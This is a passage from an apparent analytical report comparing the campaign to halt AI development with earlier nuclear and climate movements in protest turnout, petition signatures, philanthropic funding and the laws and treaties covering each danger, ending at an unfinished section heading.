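| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | Around 1,000 | Unnamed, in Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | March for regulation, London | Hundreds | Royle |

These numbers partly reflect how much work the organisers put in. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, and the organiser says this was because he was busy that month and put far less work into it. In his experience, attendance always depends strongly on that work. A campaign whose turnout depends this much on one person's schedule is still very small, but it may also have sympathisers whom nobody has had time to invite.

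### Signatures

Petitions make the campaign look far bigger than rallies do. The 2023 pause letter drew 31,810 signatures. The 2025 superintelligence statement drew 134,015 by the later count, or about 134 for every person at the largest reported rally.

Signing shows less commitment than marching. It is quick and requires nothing afterwards, while a marcher gives up most of a day, may have to buy a train ticket, and stands in public beside strangers whose placards may be embarrassing. Signatures can also come in from all over the world for months or years, whereas marchers have to be in one place on one afternoon. Joining a campaign's mailing list is similar to signing, which may be why tens of thousands of new names in September produced no comparable crowd in the following weeks.

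The British campaign against the hydrogen bomb also had far more signatures than marchers. A petition begun in 1954 collected a million names, and 8,000 people took part in the last day of the first Aldermaston march in 1958. That is 125 signatures per marcher, almost the same ratio as for AI, although all the British names came from one country. The nuclear freeze campaign was very different at its height. Its California organisers gathered more than 700,000 signatures, and up to a million people joined the New York march. AI campaigners have so far collected about as many signatures as a modest national petition, and their crowds have been the size of a local protest.

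### Campaigns at the same age

The large nuclear and climate protests came decades after those causes began, so comparing them with AI protests in 2026 may be unfair. Most people first learned about this kind of AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about nuclear weapons when Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945. James Hansen's Senate testimony put global warming on the front pages in June 1988. Comparing the campaigns four years after these events would mean comparing AI protests in late 2026 with nuclear protests in 1949 and climate protests in 1992.

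When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Federation of American Scientists, which never had more than about 3,000 members, was in decline. The antinuclear group SANE was not founded until 1957. The Communists started a rival petition in 1950 that gathered far more names, but it was part of a campaign run in the interests of the Soviet Union.

Climate campaigners in 1992 had professional organisations and a new UN treaty to work on, but no mass movement. The group 350.org was not founded until 2008, and the school strikes did not begin until 2018.

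In their first four years, AI campaigners have staged more independent street protests than either the nuclear or the climate campaign had at the same age. They have a federation in more than fifteen countries, and they have held a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses and a rally of perhaps 1,000 people. Unlike the physicists of 1949, they can recruit online and copy methods that earlier movements had to invent. KQED notes that some of the founders of Irreplaceable were experienced climate activists. A campaign should therefore achieve more in four years today than it could in the 1940s.

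The result changes if we count from the first expert warnings. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. AI has gone 75 years since then without a mass protest. The largest nuclear demonstrations came 39 years after Bohr's memorandum, and the largest climate demonstrations came 54 years after experts warned President Johnson. But Turing was speculating about machines that nobody could build, much as Arrhenius had speculated about a warmer planet in 1896.

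A fairer starting point might be 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, which gives AI twelve years. By 1956, twelve years after Bohr's memorandum, 32 million Japanese people had signed the petition against hydrogen bombs, although the first Aldermaston march was still two years away. In 1977, twelve years after the Johnson report, there was hardly any climate campaign. The campaign to halt AI is between those two in size.

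The campaign is young, so its small size is unsurprising, but its age does not explain what would make it grow. Neither the nuclear nor the climate movement grew steadily with age. The Japanese petition reached its enormous total within about two years of the Bravo test. The march to Central Park came twenty-six months after Forsberg's *Call to Halt*, and the global strikes of September 2019 came thirteen months after Thunberg's first strike. Those campaigns could draw on older organisations, and events had frightened people. AI campaigners have now had a clear demand for three years and eight months, longer than any of those intervals.

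### Can a campaign keep up with AI?

A stronger version of the argument from lack of time concerns the speed of the technology. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours.

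The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. For anyone who judges the danger by what models can do, the serious part of AI's history therefore began less than two years ago, and the campaign is effectively much less than four years old.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it becomes about ten times as long each year. Over 26 months, the time between Forsberg's proposal and the freeze campaign's rally in Central Park, it would grow about 150-fold, from 27 hours to some 4,000, or about two years of full-time work. The planned nuclear buildup that Forsberg opposed would have added 20,000 weapons to an existing 50,000, an increase of 40%. By the time an AI campaign growing as quickly as hers reached its peak, the technology would be very different from the one it set out to stop.

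Protest grows more slowly. At the British organiser's doubling time of seven months, crowds would slightly more than triple each year, and a rally of 1,000 would grow to a million in just under six years. He did not mean the figure to be precise, and growth since early 2025 seems to have been faster, from fewer than 50 people to about 1,000, if Mills's number is right. Small crowds can multiply this quickly because they need only a few hundred more people to do so.

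METR's estimate does not show how fast the danger is growing. Its tasks are largely software work, and a longer horizon on those tasks provides little direct evidence about whether a model would try to escape human control. Most people also do not follow such measurements. They notice a lost job or a hacked company, which may happen long after AI becomes capable of causing it, or never.

The speed of AI progress could also help the campaigners. *One year of PauseAI UK* assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming worried, so every advance in AI worries more people. The organiser therefore expects AI progress to bring in most of the recruits and sees his own job as giving worried people something to do. The September sign-ups fit this idea, but the small October rally outside OpenAI suggests that getting worried people to take part is harder.

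He gives the chapter, with its current staff and funding, about a 20% chance of gathering 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world. He defines "dedicated" as giving five hours a month. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* gives perhaps a one-in-three chance that some event within two years will make millions of people angry enough to support protests against increasingly powerful AI. According to the paper, the cause is more likely to be mass unemployment or government surveillance than fear of extinction.

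## How much money goes to restraining AI, nuclear arms and emissions?

Few people campaign to halt AI, but the wider field of AI safety is well funded. It covers research, training and policy work meant to keep AI from causing serious harm, and much of that work is based on the assumption that AI development will continue. The field's main philanthropic funders gave about $566 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of what foundations gave to limit climate change in 2024 and about twelve times what private donors had been giving each year to reduce nuclear danger.

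### Totals for the three causes

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), the latest estimate, puts 2024 giving by foundations and individuals at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion for mitigation, meaning work to limit climate change rather than adapt to it. Foundations alone gave about $6 billion, 30% more than in 2023, as Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. The $6 billion is the fairer figure to compare with AI and nuclear giving, because those totals also consist mainly of grants from foundations and organised funds.

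For nuclear weapons, the best source is a database kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used it to estimate private giving at about $47 million a year. She doesn't specify which years that average covers, but the data she charts run from 2014 to 2020. The money paid for research, policy analysis, communications training and public engagement. She compares it with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government was spending on the weapons themselves.

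The AI figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform that passes donations to AI safety projects. They stand as of 1 November 2026, and many are estimates. The bulletin does not add them up, but its rows give these totals:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
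| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funds | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Some dollars are counted twice, because several of these funds pass on money from the others. For example, Coefficient Giving supports the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to matter much, and a rough test supports this. Leaving out Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which all distribute other people's money, lowers the 2025 total by 4% and the 2026 total by 6%.

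A bigger uncertainty is which grants count as AI funding. Manifund's $409 million figure for Coefficient combines Coefficient's AI fund ($324 million) with a second fund for global catastrophic risks, which may include other dangers such as pandemics. The $1 billion for 2026 is also allocated to catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient's public database omits some very large AI grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution.

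The 2026 column is also partly a forecast. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. If the foundation gave nothing this year and Longview gave the same amount as in 2025, the total would still be about $1.46 billion, more than two and a half times the 2025 figure.

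| Cause | Period | Private giving | Relative to AI safety in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation, foundations and individuals | 2024 | $11.7–18.4 billion | 21 to 33 times |
| Climate mitigation, foundations only | 2024 | About $6 billion | 11 times |
| AI safety | 2025 | About $566 million | 1 |
| AI safety, expected | 2026 | About $1.85 billion | 3.3 times |
| Nuclear security | Yearly average, published 2022 | About $47 million | One-twelfth |

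The ratios are approximate because they compare different years, and they are changing fast. Early signs suggest that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025. If foundations still give about $6 billion to climate work, AI safety will receive almost a third as much in 2026, or about 39 times the old nuclear average.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves the nuclear field

Nuclear giving was small and depended on very few donors. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, supplied about $15 million of the $47 million. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million round of grants that would end in 2023.

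The MacArthur Foundation's reason was that it could not reach the target it set in 2015, which was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the board saw evidence that its grants were having an effect but decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* adds that such programmes are designed to be temporary.

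The Arms Control Association, which relied on MacArthur for a quarter of its $1.6 million budget, was puzzled that the board did not choose a more attainable goal. The objection is reasonable, because eliminating the world's stockpiles within ten years was never likely, and a foundation that judges itself by such a target will nearly always conclude that it has failed. Toma expected MacArthur's departure to leave the field with about $42 million a year, even after Longview Philanthropy arrived with plans to give about $10 million. Longview's target for AI this year is twenty times what it planned to give to the nuclear field.

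MacArthur's history also shows that philanthropy had little to do with the largest nuclear protest. The foundation formally began its nuclear programme in 1984, two years after the march to Central Park. Over the next four decades it made nearly 2,000 grants totalling about $550 million, before adjusting for inflation. AI safety funders gave slightly more than that in 2025 alone, yet AI protests remained tiny. The nuclear freeze campaign had churches and volunteers, which foundation grants do not easily replace.

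### What the AI money pays for

Most of the AI money goes to experts. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). That is about three-fifths of the year's total from all funders. Its large recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research. Macroscopic focuses on preventing misuse, on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on the welfare of those systems.

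Some of the money helps worried people change careers. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000 each, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A young engineer frightened by AI can therefore apply for a salary to study the problem, whereas a protest group will probably ask the same person to hand out leaflets unpaid. This is one way the field's preference for an inside strategy sustains itself. Donors may be drawing away some of the people who would otherwise organise marches, though nobody has measured how many.

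None of the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin lists halting AI as its main purpose. The closest is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose founding donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His priorities include off-switches, veto committees, speed limits on AI development and data-centre certification. All of these could slow AI and some could stop it, but the fund also supports constructive uses of AI and many kinds of research.

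The Future of Life Institute runs its own campaigns and also funds other groups. In 2025 it made eight grants totaling $7.1 million. The largest, $2.3 million, went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and $1 million went to HITRECORD. The institute also pays people who make online content about AI's dangers. The grants exclude spending on its own campaigns, so they do not measure its support for a halt.

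Donors are also cautious about public campaigning. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's grant process, says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was disputed. The panel had no veto, but some applications that the fund's evaluators favoured did not go through. A group planning to block the doors of an AI company would probably struggle to get a grant under this policy.

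Nobody seems to have published a combined budget for the groups that want a halt, so their share of AI safety funding can only be guessed. The Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget supported 11.5 full-time staff, or about $139,000 each. At that rate, 100 full-time campaigners for a halt would cost about $14 million, or 2.5% of what AI safety funders gave in 2025. The street groups rely mostly on volunteers and almost certainly have fewer than 100 paid staff. Adding ControlAI and the campaigning part of the Future of Life Institute would raise the figure. A few per cent is a reasonable guess, which could be less than the $47 million that nuclear work once received.

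Climate and nuclear donors do not mainly pay for marches either. The best-funded sector in climate philanthropy is clean electricity, at $840 million, and Toma describes the grassroots nuclear groups as few and under-resourced. The totals therefore show how much donors care about each danger, but they are a bad guide to how much money goes to protest. Election spending is separate from both. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 political committees that favour AI safety had become "a major funding force".

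### Fortunes that depend on AI

AI safety relies on one donor even more than nuclear security relied on MacArthur. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied 72% of the 2025 total, while MacArthur supplied 32% of nuclear giving. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

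The couple's fortune came from Facebook, but part of it is now in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved Anthropic shares worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial profile. Bass (2026), a hostile critic, estimated in a self-described audit on X that the shares had since risen to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He was using the figure to argue for a congressional investigation. Tallinn also has a stake in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that he led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety.

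The OpenAI Foundation's dependence is more direct, because it owns a large part of OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme.

Far more AI money may be coming. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, investors valued it at a record $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their own shares, or $112 billion. Many employees also intend to give, but most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

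The money promised is not guaranteed. The company's own filing calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, made the same point about the company's fund and its offer to match employees' donations by up to three to one. Sataua's estimate of nearly $80 billion dates from late October. Four weeks later the same pledge was worth $112 billion because the share price had risen, and a fall in the price would shrink it just as quickly.

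It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety, let alone to campaigns for a halt. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. A twentieth of that would double the amount expected to go to AI safety this year. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient, "a favorite of Anthropic executives", and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels people expect for the new money.

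Anyone seeking money for a halt is in an awkward position, because a halt that worked would probably lower the value of AI companies and so the wealth of the donors most interested in AI's dangers. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Donors in the field have noticed the problem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One colleague passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to such a fall.

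The field already lost a major source of funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and recipients of grants from its founder's Future Fund faced demands to return the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes one view that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face such demands even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Such a collapse would still shrink future gifts.

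A donor with a financial interest does not necessarily act on it. Tallinn profits if Anthropic grows, yet he funds work on restrictions that could hold the company back. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would, by default, donate their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their funding of AI policy independent. The policy appears to cover investments made through Coefficient's grant programmes, so it may not apply to the older Anthropic shares. The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A campaign for a halt would benefit from more donors like Astralis, or from many small donors, as a membership organisation has.

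### Do donors manufacture the fear?

Some opponents of AI regulation say the money explains the public's worry. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced Sacks's figures to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt attributed more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the founder of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried. She considers the result "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one."

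Her $1 billion is plausible and may be low, because Manifund's database has recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007. But her figure counts money for efforts "to study or mitigate" existential risk, which would include a university group that tests ways to control a model and never addresses the public. The total mostly reflects spending on research and professional advocacy, though Sacks treated it as "propaganda money".

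A larger figure circulated in 2026, when the Bull Moose Project, a political group, claimed that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in pledges. The New York Post used the figure in an article on "AI doomerism". The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the article deceptive. The Post reported that $611 million went to candidates, undisclosed political spending and AI safety organisations. If that is part of the $5.9 billion, as it seems to be, about nine-tenths of the money went elsewhere. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient works on.

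Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as a sign that donors had changed American opinion. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their media and recent economic growth, so the comparison is weak evidence for any single cause.

Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks, and that it also wants AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this giving, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires discuss. His point has become harder to maintain. A poll cited in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that by September 2026, 63%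 of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", which is the fear donors have paid people to study. Trump had complained that week of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

Donors have helped to spread the idea. Coefficient invites applications for media projects, and the Future of Life Institute funds content creators. But the critics have not shown that Americans would be calm without the donors. People have also heard warnings from Hinton, the heads of AI companies and employees who resigned, and in September 2026 they read about AI agents hacking companies. Executives' warnings are persuasive partly because they sell the product, and in another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of voters believed that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

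Weiss-Blatt is right that the professional field depends on a few rich people, but her description fits PauseAI's volunteers less well. The small crowds suggest that donors weren't spending $566 million a year to build a mass movement.

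## Which laws and institutions control each danger?

Campaigners usually want governments to put their demands into law, and the three dangers differ greatly in how much law already covers them. Nuclear weapons have an international inspectorate and a treaty that forbids most countries to build them. Nearly every country has joined the climate treaties, but nobody can force a country to meet its targets. AI has one strong regional law, several government testing institutes and a growing number of declarations. As of December 2026, no international treaty limits how capable an AI model may become.

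### Nuclear weapons

An American plan to put atomic energy under United Nations control failed in 1946, and governments took another eleven years to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Its job is to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverts material to bombs. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million, somewhat less than private donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

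Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records of its uranium and plutonium with what they find on site. They leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and many governments have since agreed to let them visit undeclared sites too. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot shut a programme down itself. The Council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

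Most of these inspections rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspection. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty therefore does little to stop a government determined to leave. Still, nine countries have the bomb today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it in the 1970s.

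The test bans are less complete. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Some of them, including the United States and China, have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An organisation in Vienna already runs the treaty's monitoring network, which can detect nuclear tests.

The agreements between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest arsenals, but most have now lapsed. In 1972 the two governments froze the number of their missile launchers. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 intermediate-range missiles while each other's inspectors watched. These agreements and later cuts helped bring the world's stockpile down from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019. New START, the last of these agreements,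 limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving both arsenals with no binding limit for the first time in more than fifty years.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest legal model for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It outlaws developing, testing and possessing nuclear weapons. Campaigners did a great deal to bring it about, and their coalition won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't bind any country that does. A superintelligence treaty would have the same defect if the United States and China stayed out.

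### Climate change

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess research. It has a tiny secretariat in Geneva, its scientists work unpaid, and it cannot order anyone to do anything. It has influence partly because governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so they cannot easily disown the findings later.

The 1992 framework convention obliges its members to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them. It also set rich countries a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, China and India had no limits, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target.

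After that experience, negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement let each country choose its own target. Members must submit a new plan every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing a target. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, and President Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention and the IPCC the same month.

None of these agreements lets an international body close a coal plant. National governments can, and Britain closed its last one in 2024.

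### AI rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also assess and reduce serious risks from models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold PauseAI uses in its proposal for a pause. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore keep a model off the European market much more easily than it can stop a company from training one.

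The United States has no comparable federal statute, but in June 2026 its executive branch took two frontier models off the market. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. At the government's request, OpenAI then delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 until July.

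The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing without explicit congressional authority and in near-total secrecy. The centre is a liberal think tank that often opposes the president, but some Republicans were uneasy too. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, announced a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations. The episode suggests that governments have some power over AI, because officials needed only days to remove two of the most advanced models from public use. But the controls applied to finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train the next one.

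OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have also made voluntary promises to the White House, signing an accord on safety practices on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration has since set deadlines for carrying it out: 31 December for hiring outside auditors, and January for control standards and board reviews.

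Several governments also have institutes that test models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, with an initial £100 million. It has more than 100 technical staff but no legal power to demand a model or block its release. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with up to $10 million from Congress. The AI institutes mostly depend on companies agreeing to give them access, whereas IAEA inspectors can rely on treaties when they ask to see a reactor.

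### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, somewhat like the IPCC, and a governance dialogue, but neither can bind anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage, through misuse or by acting on its own. Governments then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027.

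On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". His second term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

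Guterres did not ask for a halt, and many governments would oppose one. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a summit whose participants wanted both more AI in poorer countries and an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed shared regional pools of chips, and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. The two aims are compatible if restrictions cover only the most powerful systems, but a government that has just obtained its first large computers may be reluctant to accept limits on their use.

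France gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on the first day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch version also lists "verification" among the areas needing immediate results, a word missing from the Canadian text.

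The developers promised to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training. This is the closest the declaration comes to a halt, but each company would decide when to use these mechanisms because the signers set no level of danger at which anyone must stop. The declaration also calls for outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

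### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte's original version, sponsored in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

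The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, including compute. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to order a halt, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's recent trend continued, the length of task that AI can complete would increase 32-fold in that period.

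Two other bills are more direct. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to a critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

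None of these is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor as of mid-September. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a development project? |
|---|---|---|
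| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force since 1970 | Yes, in members without nuclear weapons, if sanctions or inspections work |
| 2017 prohibition treaty | In force since 2021 | Yes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Paris Agreement on climate | In force since 2016 | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its model rules | It can keep a model off the European market |
| US export controls | Used on two models in June 2026 | They stopped public access, not training |
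| Paris Call on AI | Voluntary | No, unless a company chooses to stop |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Bills | They could block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | It could shut down an existing system |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, through limits on capability growth or an emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Yes |

### How long the first treaties took

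If any binding treaty counts, AI got one faster than nuclear weapons or climate change did. In September 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely leaves out national security and research on systems not yet in use, so it would not slow a frontier AI laboratory.

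A fairer comparison would also include when governments first accepted limits on the size of nuclear arsenals or the amount of emissions. The dates below are when negotiators adopted or signed each treaty.

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Hiroshima, 1945 | Advisers' report to President Johnson, 1965 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| First binding treaty | Partial test ban, 1963 | Framework convention, 1992 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
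| Delay | 18 years | 27 years | 2 years |
| First binding limits on the danger itself | US-Soviet missile agreement, 1972 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | None |
| Delay | 27 years | 32 years | 4 years so far |

If we count from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, the AI delays are 10 years and 12 years so far. If we include the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, the nuclear delay falls to 14 years, although no country was planning explosions there. On any of these counts, AI law is not late by the standards of the older causes. But if governments took as long to limit AI as they took to limit missiles, the first limits would arrive in 2049.

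### Do institutions follow movements?

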